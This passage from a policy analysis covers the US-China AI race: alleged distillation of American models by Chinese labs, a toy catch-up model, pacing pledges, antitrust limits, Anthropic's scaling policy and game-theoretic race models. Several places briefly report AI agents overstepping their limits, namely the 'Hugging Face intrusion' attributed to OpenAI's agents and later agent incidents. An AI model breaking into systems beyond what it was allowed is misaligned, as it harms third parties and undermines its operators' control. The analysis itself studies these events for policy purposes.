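The advisory also questioned the claim that DeepSeek trained a frontier model for $5.6 million. That figure left out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

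China denies the charge. Its foreign ministry called the American claims "utterly groundless" in April, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), and in September it credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that the accusations lacked any evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models come out after the American ones, and that many American companies distill Chinese models.

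The point about timing is partly right. CyberScoop reports that the agencies listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled for its K2 and K3 models. But Fable 5 was new in June, Anthropic switched it off for more than two weeks that month, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's answers could have contributed only to the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot could still have used older American models earlier.

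Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic competes with these labs and used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. The Chinese government wants to present its companies as innovators.

Some evidence comes from outside the two governments and Anthropic. When Kimi K2.5 came out in January, its responses sometimes identified it as Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These errors suggest distillation, but they can also come from training on chatbot conversations posted online.

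Chinese labs have very probably distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic is very unlikely to have invented 16 million exchanges, and the denials don't address its account in any detail. This evidence doesn't show how much the Chinese labs gained from distillation.

### How much of the progress came from distillation?

CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble unless it helped them. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the exchanges Anthropic counted came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek used to train R1, but a third would be about 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek made only about 1% of the three labs' exchanges, so if they were all of similar length, it got less data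 from Claude than it used for R1.

The differences between the Chinese labs are also some evidence against the view that distillation explains nearly all of their progress. MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet the British and American testing institutes chose DeepSeek's model when they wanted to test China's best. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and American officials say that DeepSeek also distilled models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

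Chan told Congress that the distillation campaigns were serious but did "not fully explain" Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise the Chinese labs' own innovations. Cheung, who is much more alarmed about distillation, also calls its role important but "not decisive". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a shortcut that can't replace deeper innovation.

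Reinforcement learning is the strongest reason to doubt that Chinese labs depend heavily on distilling American models. Training on another model's answers is a good way to get a model started, but the largest gains in reasoning come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts and those answers are much less useful. They aren't strictly necessary at the start, either. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any example answers. The training was less efficient and the results were rougher, but the model learned to reason.

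Chinese labs now do this kind of training at a very large scale. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and testing K3. Sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in which a model can try things out. K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard, and the head of Arena told The Information that the model challenged the idea that Chinese labs advance simply by distilling American ones.

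But reinforcement learning can overlap with distillation. A lab needs problems for its model to attempt and a way to grade the answers, and Anthropic says Chinese labs used Claude for both. DeepSeek, for instance, prompted Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A Chinese lab that lost access to American models could still train on maths and code that a computer can check, but it would have more trouble with tasks that need a capable judge.

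Chinese labs would also need to replace the data they get by distilling American models. American labs pay companies such as Scale AI to have experts write problems and solutions. CNAS takes the small size of this industry in China as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* replies that such a business is easy to start and that Chinese companies would meet the demand if it arose. This seems right because China has plenty of experts, though hiring them would cost more than querying Claude and take time to organise.

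Interconnected therefore expects that ending distillation would set Chinese labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than big companies with plenty of their own data. The Fudan article also predicts higher costs and a shortage of good synthetic data in the short term, followed by more innovation. This difference between labs makes it harder for the United States to slow down alone, because even one Chinese lab that has little need for American models could overtake American labs.

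### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the mix of independent progress and learning from the leader. It does not come from any published study, and its numbers are invented to be roughly plausible. Suppose that the follower's progress in a year is

follower's yearly gain = a + k × G

where a is the progress it makes independently, G is the leader's current lead and k is how strongly the follower learns from the leader. The further behind it is, the more it has to learn, so the second part shrinks as the gap closes. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, make a similar assumption in an economic model. In their model, extra distilled data helps less and less, and a lab that only distills never catches its teacher.

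Suppose also that the leader gains 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and is 6.25 points ahead, which is five months of progress. If the gap is stable, the follower must be gaining 15 points a year too. An independent follower makes all 15 points by itself. A mixed follower makes 5 by itself and learns the other 10 from the leader, so its k is 10 / 6.25, or 1.6. A dependent follower learns all 15 from the leader, so its k is 2.4. Before the slowdown, all three followers improve at the same rate and are the same distance behind, so the index can't be used to tell them apart.

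| Follower | a | k | If the leader stops | If the leader halves its pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 | 0 | Draws level in 5 months | Overtakes in 10 months |
| Mixed | 5 | 1.6 | Draws level in about 8 months | Settles about 1.6 points behind |
| Dependent | 0 | 2.4 | Never quite draws level | Settles about 3.1 points behind |

The mixed follower takes longer to catch up than the independent one because it has less to learn as the gap closes. Its speed falls from 15 points a year to 5 by the time it draws level, which takes ln(1 + kG/a) / k years, where ln is the natural logarithm. That comes to 0.69 years, or about eight months. After that, it has nobody to learn from and continues at 5 points a year. The frontier would then be Chinese, but it would move at a third of its old speed. With an independent follower, the Americans would lose the lead in five months, and the frontier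 would then advance as fast as before.

The dependent follower, which cannot make progress by itself, never fully catches up, but it closes half of the remaining gap every three and a half months. After a year it is only about 0.6 points behind, and American labs would have given up nearly all of their lead.

Halving the pace works much better than stopping. If the leader gains 7.5 points a year, the mixed follower closes the gap only to about 1.6 points. At that distance, the follower's own 5 points a year and what it still learns from the leader add up to 7.5, so both move at the same pace from then on. The leader stays ahead as long as it moves faster than a, the follower's own pace, and is eventually overtaken if it moves more slowly. American labs could therefore slow down alone, at least for a while, if they knew a and stayed above it.

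The real a wouldn't stay constant. It would fall if export controls left Chinese labs further behind in compute, which Epoch AI considers possible in the near term. It would rise if Chinese models became good enough to speed up their makers' research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS. American labs could also use their best models this way, but that wouldn't help a lab that had paused its research.

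### Measuring a and k

Estimates of the gap can't determine a and k while the gap stays roughly constant, because every follower in the table would produce the same history. Epoch AI's guess that distillation makes compute go several times further doesn't determine k either, because it measures how much compute a lab saves when it has a stronger teacher, not how fast the lab would progress once the teacher stopped improving.

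The most direct test of how much distillation helps would be to train a Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. Outsiders can't do this, according to CNAS, because they would need the lab's unfinished model, its private training data and the distilled answers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results may not hold for the largest models. Comparing test scores doesn't help much either, because Chinese models may do relatively well at science and coding either because those skills are easier to distill or because the labs concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

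*America First* proposes a new statistic, the share of each non-American release that comes from the public capabilities of American models. This would be very useful, but estimating it runs into the same problems.

Changes in access may be more informative. If k is large, Chinese progress should speed up after a big American release and slow when American companies hold models back. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from April 2026. Analysts could compare how long Chinese labs take to match it with how long they took to match models that anyone could use. A much longer delay would suggest a large k, although such a large jump in ability might take longer to match anyway. The roughly two weeks in June when nobody could use Fable 5 were too short to show anything.

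Researchers could also look at individual labs. If a lab lost access to American models and its next release was still as good as the trend predicted, its *a* would be high. But it might have switched to another teacher model. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to distill from, so labs need Claude or GPT less. Chinese labs can distill from one another's models without any American company noticing. This helps weaker labs catch up with the best Chinese lab, but it doesn't by itself advance the best one.

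The evidence fits a mixed follower better than either extreme. Chinese labs have invented enough, and done enough of their own reinforcement learning, that *a* can't be zero. Nor can *k* be zero, given how much trouble they have taken to query American models. A much more precise estimate would need data that the labs keep private.

### Slowing releases or slowing research

Chinese labs mostly learn from what American labs make public, so an American lab that withholds a new model slows them even if it keeps developing better ones. *America First* relies on this when it suggests that American labs could release more capable models more slowly and still keep their lead.

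In the illustration, suppose that the American labs stop releasing models but keep improving them internally at 15 points a year. The mixed follower matches the best public American model after about eight months, as before, but by then the best private American model is more than 10 points ahead of the follower, up from 6.25 at the start. An independent follower would stay 6.25 points behind the best private model, because it never needed the American releases.

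Customers would not benefit from a lead in unreleased models. After eight months, the best model the public could use would be Chinese and probably open-weight, and American companies would be under heavy pressure to release what they had. They would also have to keep their methods secret while researchers changed jobs and talked to one another. And a freeze on releases would not prevent accidents during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

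A pause in internal research would reduce that danger, but the American lead would shrink. It would shrink faster if American labs kept selling their existing models, because Chinese labs could keep distilling them until there was little left to learn from them. American labs could slow this by limiting access to their best models during the pause, but they would lose much of the revenue that pays for their compute.

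## What can agreements between labs achieve, and where do they stop?

American labs can agree on how to test models, report accidents and let outsiders check their work. Agreeing to slow down would be much harder, because antitrust law probably forbids it without the government's help and because Chinese labs could keep going. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let in outside evaluators and had each paused some work, but the American labs had not announced a common limit on the speed of development.

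### What the American labs have done

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI had also helped word the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

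The letter's signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole frontier. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

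News reports name signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but none from a Chinese lab, and they don't mention any invitation to Chinese labs. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 267 anonymous signatures, so someone at a Chinese lab could have signed. But the letter was a request to the US government, which an employee of DeepSeek or Moonshot would have found awkward to sign.

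In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on labs to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that the Hugging Face intrusion showed what badly controlled agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each frontier lab would first give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the lab followed its stated safety practices. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

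Amodei's plan includes no agreement between American and Chinese labs. Chinese labs would be involved only at the last step, through their government. Until then, he wants to keep them behind with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The two governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan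 an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could adopt all of these measures without slowing down.

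Each actual pause was one company's decision. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after further incidents with its agents.

Anthropic followed on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps the company had taken. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the pre-training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

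UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives more detail on the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was unhappy with progress by January. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, but did not announce a matching delay.

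### How competitors enter a lab's safety policy

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell short of what a model's capabilities required. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

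Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic must now pause in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor that has such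 a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a high bar for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

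A competitor a few months behind weakens the commitment considerably, because the time it needs to catch up limits how long a pause can last. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model, and the best Chinese lab needs nine months to match it. Anthropic might have to pause at first. But the policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant", and the lead shrinks with every month of the pause. Anthropic could eventually decide that its lead was no longer significant and resume, whether or not it had solved the safety problem.

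At present, though, OpenAI matters most to this clause because it is much closer to Anthropic than any Chinese lab is. If the leading American labs agreed to pause together, Anthropic would no longer need to worry about OpenAI, and the Chinese labs would become decisive. The next competitor would probably be Moonshot or Z.ai. The rule on matching safe competitors has a similar weakness. It would not apply if a single Chinese lab were close behind and couldn't show that its model was safe, even if every American lab had excellent safeguards.

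These clauses set a minimum, and Anthropic can do more. Since April, it has stated in the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. The November delay was a precaution of this kind. It shows that a lab may slow down when its policy doesn't force it to, but rivals can't base their plans on a decision that the lab is free to reverse.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes future coordination harder, both between labs and with governments. He also gives the company credit for announcing the change openly and in advance. A conditional promise is at least one that a company might keep under pressure. But it can't reassure a rival much when the company that made it also judges whether the conditions hold.

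### What limits an agreement among American labs

Antitrust law is the first obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers could sue for three times their losses, and the government could prosecute.

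Safety would be a risky defence if an agreement between labs were challenged under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they couldn't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An agreement on safety tests is easier to defend than one on delays, because it mainly affects how labs check their models, not how much they sell.

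Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Without that support, each lab may still slow down alone, publish testing methods for others to adopt, and join other labs in lobbying the government, as the signatories of the July letter did. A public offer to pause if a rival does the same is legally riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them.

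Congress could remove this obstacle by passing an antitrust exemption. Officials could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets them sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. A president who opposes a slowdown is unlikely to sponsor such an agreement among AI labs.

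Even if an agreement between labs were legal, it would need enforcement. Embedded evaluators could discover and report a violation, but under a voluntary agreement they couldn't stop a training run or impose a fine. A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, though most of the changes were minor. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, now says that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance.

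In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his plan. A leader has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. That is a good reason for outsiders to write the rules, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

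Labs outside an agreement limit how much time it can provide. Amodei hopes that slowing down would give an extra year or two to make AI safer. But if Chinese labs would take about nine months to reach the American labs' current level and don't slow down, the American labs would use up their lead by stopping for nine months or by working at half speed for eighteen. They would have longer if Chinese labs also slowed down, but they seem unlikely to gain two years from an agreement among themselves without losing their lead.

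Investors will also test any agreement. Anthropic went public on 19 November and reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day. Its value had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the time Amodei announced the pause. The pause therefore can't explain most of the fall, but the fall shows how quickly shareholders can change their minds. Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh the public good against profit. This protects them from some shareholder lawsuits but doesn't help the company raise money if investors lose interest.

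Customers put pressure on the labs too. A joint pause would keep American labs from losing customers to one another, but customers who wanted a newer model would have to try a Chinese one, as some did in June when Fable 5 was unavailable. The American labs could lose fewer customers by continuing to sell their existing models, as Anthropic is doing, but those models would seem more outdated each month.

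### Agreements between American and Chinese labs

Chinese and American labs have signed the same safety commitments before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set out when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

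On paper, this is close to an agreement to pause, but each company chose its own limits and nobody could punish a company that ignored them. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing its framework, as did several signatories from other countries. The framework that some Zhipu staff wrote with Concordia AI in 2026 is much more substantial, and it shows that a Chinese lab was still interested in the subject after the summit.

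The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and Western countries since 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. Chinese and Western experts can evidently agree on some of the dangers of AI. But most of them don't run labs, so they can't promise that any company will respect the red lines.

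Several laws restrict closer cooperation between labs. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a license to send it technology covered by export rules. This makes private technical exchanges with Zhipu risky, though it is the lab that has shown the most interest in shared safety rules. Published information is exempt. The department also made an exception for some technology that companies share while writing public standards, after its restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei made American engineers wary of standards meetings that Huawei also attended. An agreement on AI testing could use the same route.

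Chinese law also creates obstacles. The Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. Companies must also pass a security review before sending "important data" abroad. The counter-espionage law, which China broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security in terms vague enough to deter a careful employee from saying anything. In October, MOFCOM proposed export controls on advanced models, which could add another layer of approval.

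A Chinese regulation could make it especially hard for Chinese labs to tell American ones about hacking incidents. Since 2021, it has required software suppliers to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days. It also bars people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations, except the supplier of the affected product. If a Chinese lab's AI agent broke into other systems through an unknown flaw, the lab might be able to warn the software's supplier but not an American lab whose agents could use the same flaw.

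Commercial relations between American and Chinese labs are also poor. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operate. In a paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Because of the distillation campaigns, American labs suspect that Chinese labs would use any technical exchange to copy their work. Chinese labs have reason to suspect that safety talks are another way to hold them back, especially when the executives who call for talks also call for tighter chip controls.

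A joint slowdown could also violate competition law in both countries. American antitrust law can apply to foreign companies whose agreements affect American customers, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new products. China allows exemptions in the public interest, but a company would be unlikely to rely on one without its government's approval. In practice, labs would need permission from both governments to agree on the pace of development, so any agreement would mostly be up to the governments.

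Narrower subjects are more promising, as the table suggests.

| Subject | What a lab would have to share | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Tasks, scoring rules and settings | Some tests for weapons or hacking are dangerous to publish |
| Release thresholds | The capabilities that would make it withhold a model | Little, if each lab sets and publishes its own |
| Incident reports | What the model did and which safeguards failed | Secrecy, embarrassment and Chinese rules on security flaws |
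| Release dates | Plans for unreleased models | Antitrust law and trade secrets |
| Training limits | Compute use and research plans | Competition law, export law and a lack of trust |

Labs can share test methods, release thresholds and many incident reports by publishing them for other labs to use, without a contract or a private channel. Publishing avoids most of the trouble with export rules, because the information is public, and with antitrust law, because no lab promises to restrict output. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion is already available to any Chinese lab that wants to avoid the same mistakes. No Chinese lab has published anything as detailed about an accident of its own.

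Shared tests would be particularly useful because access to models is uneven. American and British institutes can download Chinese open-weight models and test them without permission. Chinese researchers can't do the same with Claude or GPT, so they have to rely on what the American labs report. If both sides ran the same tests in the same way, a Chinese lab could compare those reports with its own results, though it would still have to trust that the American figures were accurate.

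### The case for an agreement without China

An agreement without China can still reduce danger. The most capable models are American, as are those that caused the known serious accidents. Better containment at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would make a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion less likely whatever Moonshot does. Such measures would reduce the labs' lead only slightly, unlike a long pause, so they depend less on Chinese participation.

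Labs can also develop expertise and methods that states later adopt. A government that wants to limit training will need methods for telling whether a model is dangerous and evaluators who know how labs operate. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could find out which checks work before two governments that distrust each other have to rely on them. The signatories of the July letter asked for tools of this kind.

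There is a precedent within the United States. When Anthropic introduced its safety policy in 2023, it hoped that similar policies would become industry standards or inform legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then required large developers to have them.

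China is less certain to adopt a system designed by American companies. The Global Times has already described Amodei's plan as a way to impose "regulatory monopolies" and shut China out. Chinese labs and researchers would have more reason to accept common methods if they had helped write them, as they did with the framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI. Turning lab policies into law is also slow. California's law came two years after Anthropic's first policy, a gap longer than nearly any estimate of the American lead.

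## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments think racing is fairly safe. Each side then does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can trust a promise to slow down, even though both would prefer a mutual slowdown to a mutual race. If both governments think racing is dangerous enough, the race becomes a different game in which a mutual slowdown can last. The label matters because people use it to argue that talks are pointless.

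In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise expected any arms-control deal to be "extremely unstable" because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and argues against the commentator Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked, but a country that had paused AI development would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

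### Two games from one set of payoffs

Suppose the United States and China can each race or pace their AI development. These payoffs are invented for illustration. A sole winner gets 10, a loser gets 2, and each side gets 6 if both pace and share the outcome. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, leaves both with 0. Racing causes a catastrophe with probability q, whether one side races or both do. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 6 on average.

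| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races, the other paces | Racer 9, pacer 1.8 | Racer 5, pacer 1 |
| Both race | 5.4 each | 3 each |

When q is 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If China paces, the United States gets 9 by racing and 6 by pacing. If China races, the United States gets 5.4 by racing and 1.8 by pacing. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 5.4 instead of 6.

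When q is 0.5, a country that breaks a mutual slowdown gets 5 instead of 6, so neither country has a reason to break it. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In general, a country that breaks the slowdown gets 10(1 − q), which is less than 6 when q exceeds 0.4, so the slowdown is stable above that value.

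But mutual racing is also stable. If China races, the United States gets 3 by racing and 1 by pacing. So two governments that both think racing is very dangerous can still race because each expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and argue that a race to superintelligence is one.

The higher q is, the less each side needs to trust the other. In this example, pacing is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also pace is above 2(1 − q) / (3q). This minimum is two-thirds when q is 0.5 and 29% when q is 0.7. When q is just above the 0.4 threshold, each side has to be almost certain that the other will pace.

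Fear of losing doesn't change the threshold, which doesn't depend on the loser's payoff. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes this point against Ash. But fear of losing does make trust harder. With q at 0.5, each side would have to be 71% sure of the other if losing were as bad as a catastrophe, up from 67%.

A payoff of 0 for catastrophe is arguably far too high, since it makes human extinction only slightly worse than coming second. The same post gives a general formula for the threshold, which is a country's gain from winning alone divided by the sum of that gain and its loss in a catastrophe, both measured relative to mutual pacing. Here that is 4 / (4 + 6), or 0.4. If a catastrophe scored −30, the threshold would be 4 / (4 + 36), or 0.1, so a 10% risk would be enough to make a mutual slowdown stable.

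The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so on this scoring they should regard a deal as possible in principle. One reader replied that leaders may value winning much more than the post assumes. For an ageing leader, fast progress towards superintelligence might mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach the same two games in a different way. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all of the mental work that people do. They assume that one country will certainly develop it first, and that a country can improve its odds by accelerating at the expense of safety. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

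(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A is the payoff for coming first, B is the payoff for coming second, x is the chance that a cautious country still beats a hasty one, and c is the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left side comes to 2.4, so the countries can cooperate if they put the cost of the danger above 2.4. They can also cooperate at a lower cost if coming first is worth less or if haste improves a country's odds less.

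Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Each can threaten to race permanently if the other ever races. The threat is most effective while AGI seems distant, because a country that breaks the deal then would lose many years of benefits. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep if the countries make it early, provided each can tell when the other is cheating.

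### What each side believes

Governments act on their estimates of q. Suppose the United States estimates q at 0.5 and China estimates it at 0.2. China then expects 8 from racing alone, so it will race whatever the United States does. If the United States knows this, it will race too, because it expects 3 from racing and 1 from pacing. One government that underestimates the risk is therefore enough to cause a race, even if the true risk is 90%.

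Two worried governments can also end up in a race if one doubts that the other is worried. Suppose both believe that q is 0.5, but the Americans think there is a 40% chance that China believes it is 0.2. The Americans can then be at most 60% sure that China will pace, which is less than the two-thirds they need. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need common knowledge of the danger, so each must know that the other takes it seriously. Publishing evidence of accidents and running the same tests could help build that knowledge, even if neither side promised anything.

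*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that governments increasingly see the danger and that a moratorium on superintelligence may soon be in their own interest. It cites open letters from experts, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. But the polls are of Americans, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that public worry hasn't yet changed American policy. Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but outsiders can't tell how much weight he gives it.

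### When one side is ahead

The payoffs so far treat the two countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that one country is ahead, and that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They calculate how bad each country must consider a catastrophe, compared with the value of winning safely, before it would rather pause.

Their formulas give very different thresholds for pausing for the two countries. One example is a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty, in which the leader's advantage is twice the boost a country gets from racing. The leader will pause even against a racing rival if it thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 0.16 times the benefit of winning. It expects to win anyway, so it gains little from taking risks. The follower will join a pausing leader only if it thinks the harm would be at least 1.9 times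 the benefit. Between these two thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower races, a situation the paper calls "Subversion".

This is close to what many Americans fear from Chinese labs. But in the model, the follower's ability doesn't depend on the leader, whereas Chinese labs learn a good deal from American AI models.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

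A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when µ is 2, so that skill matters more than risk-taking.

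| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
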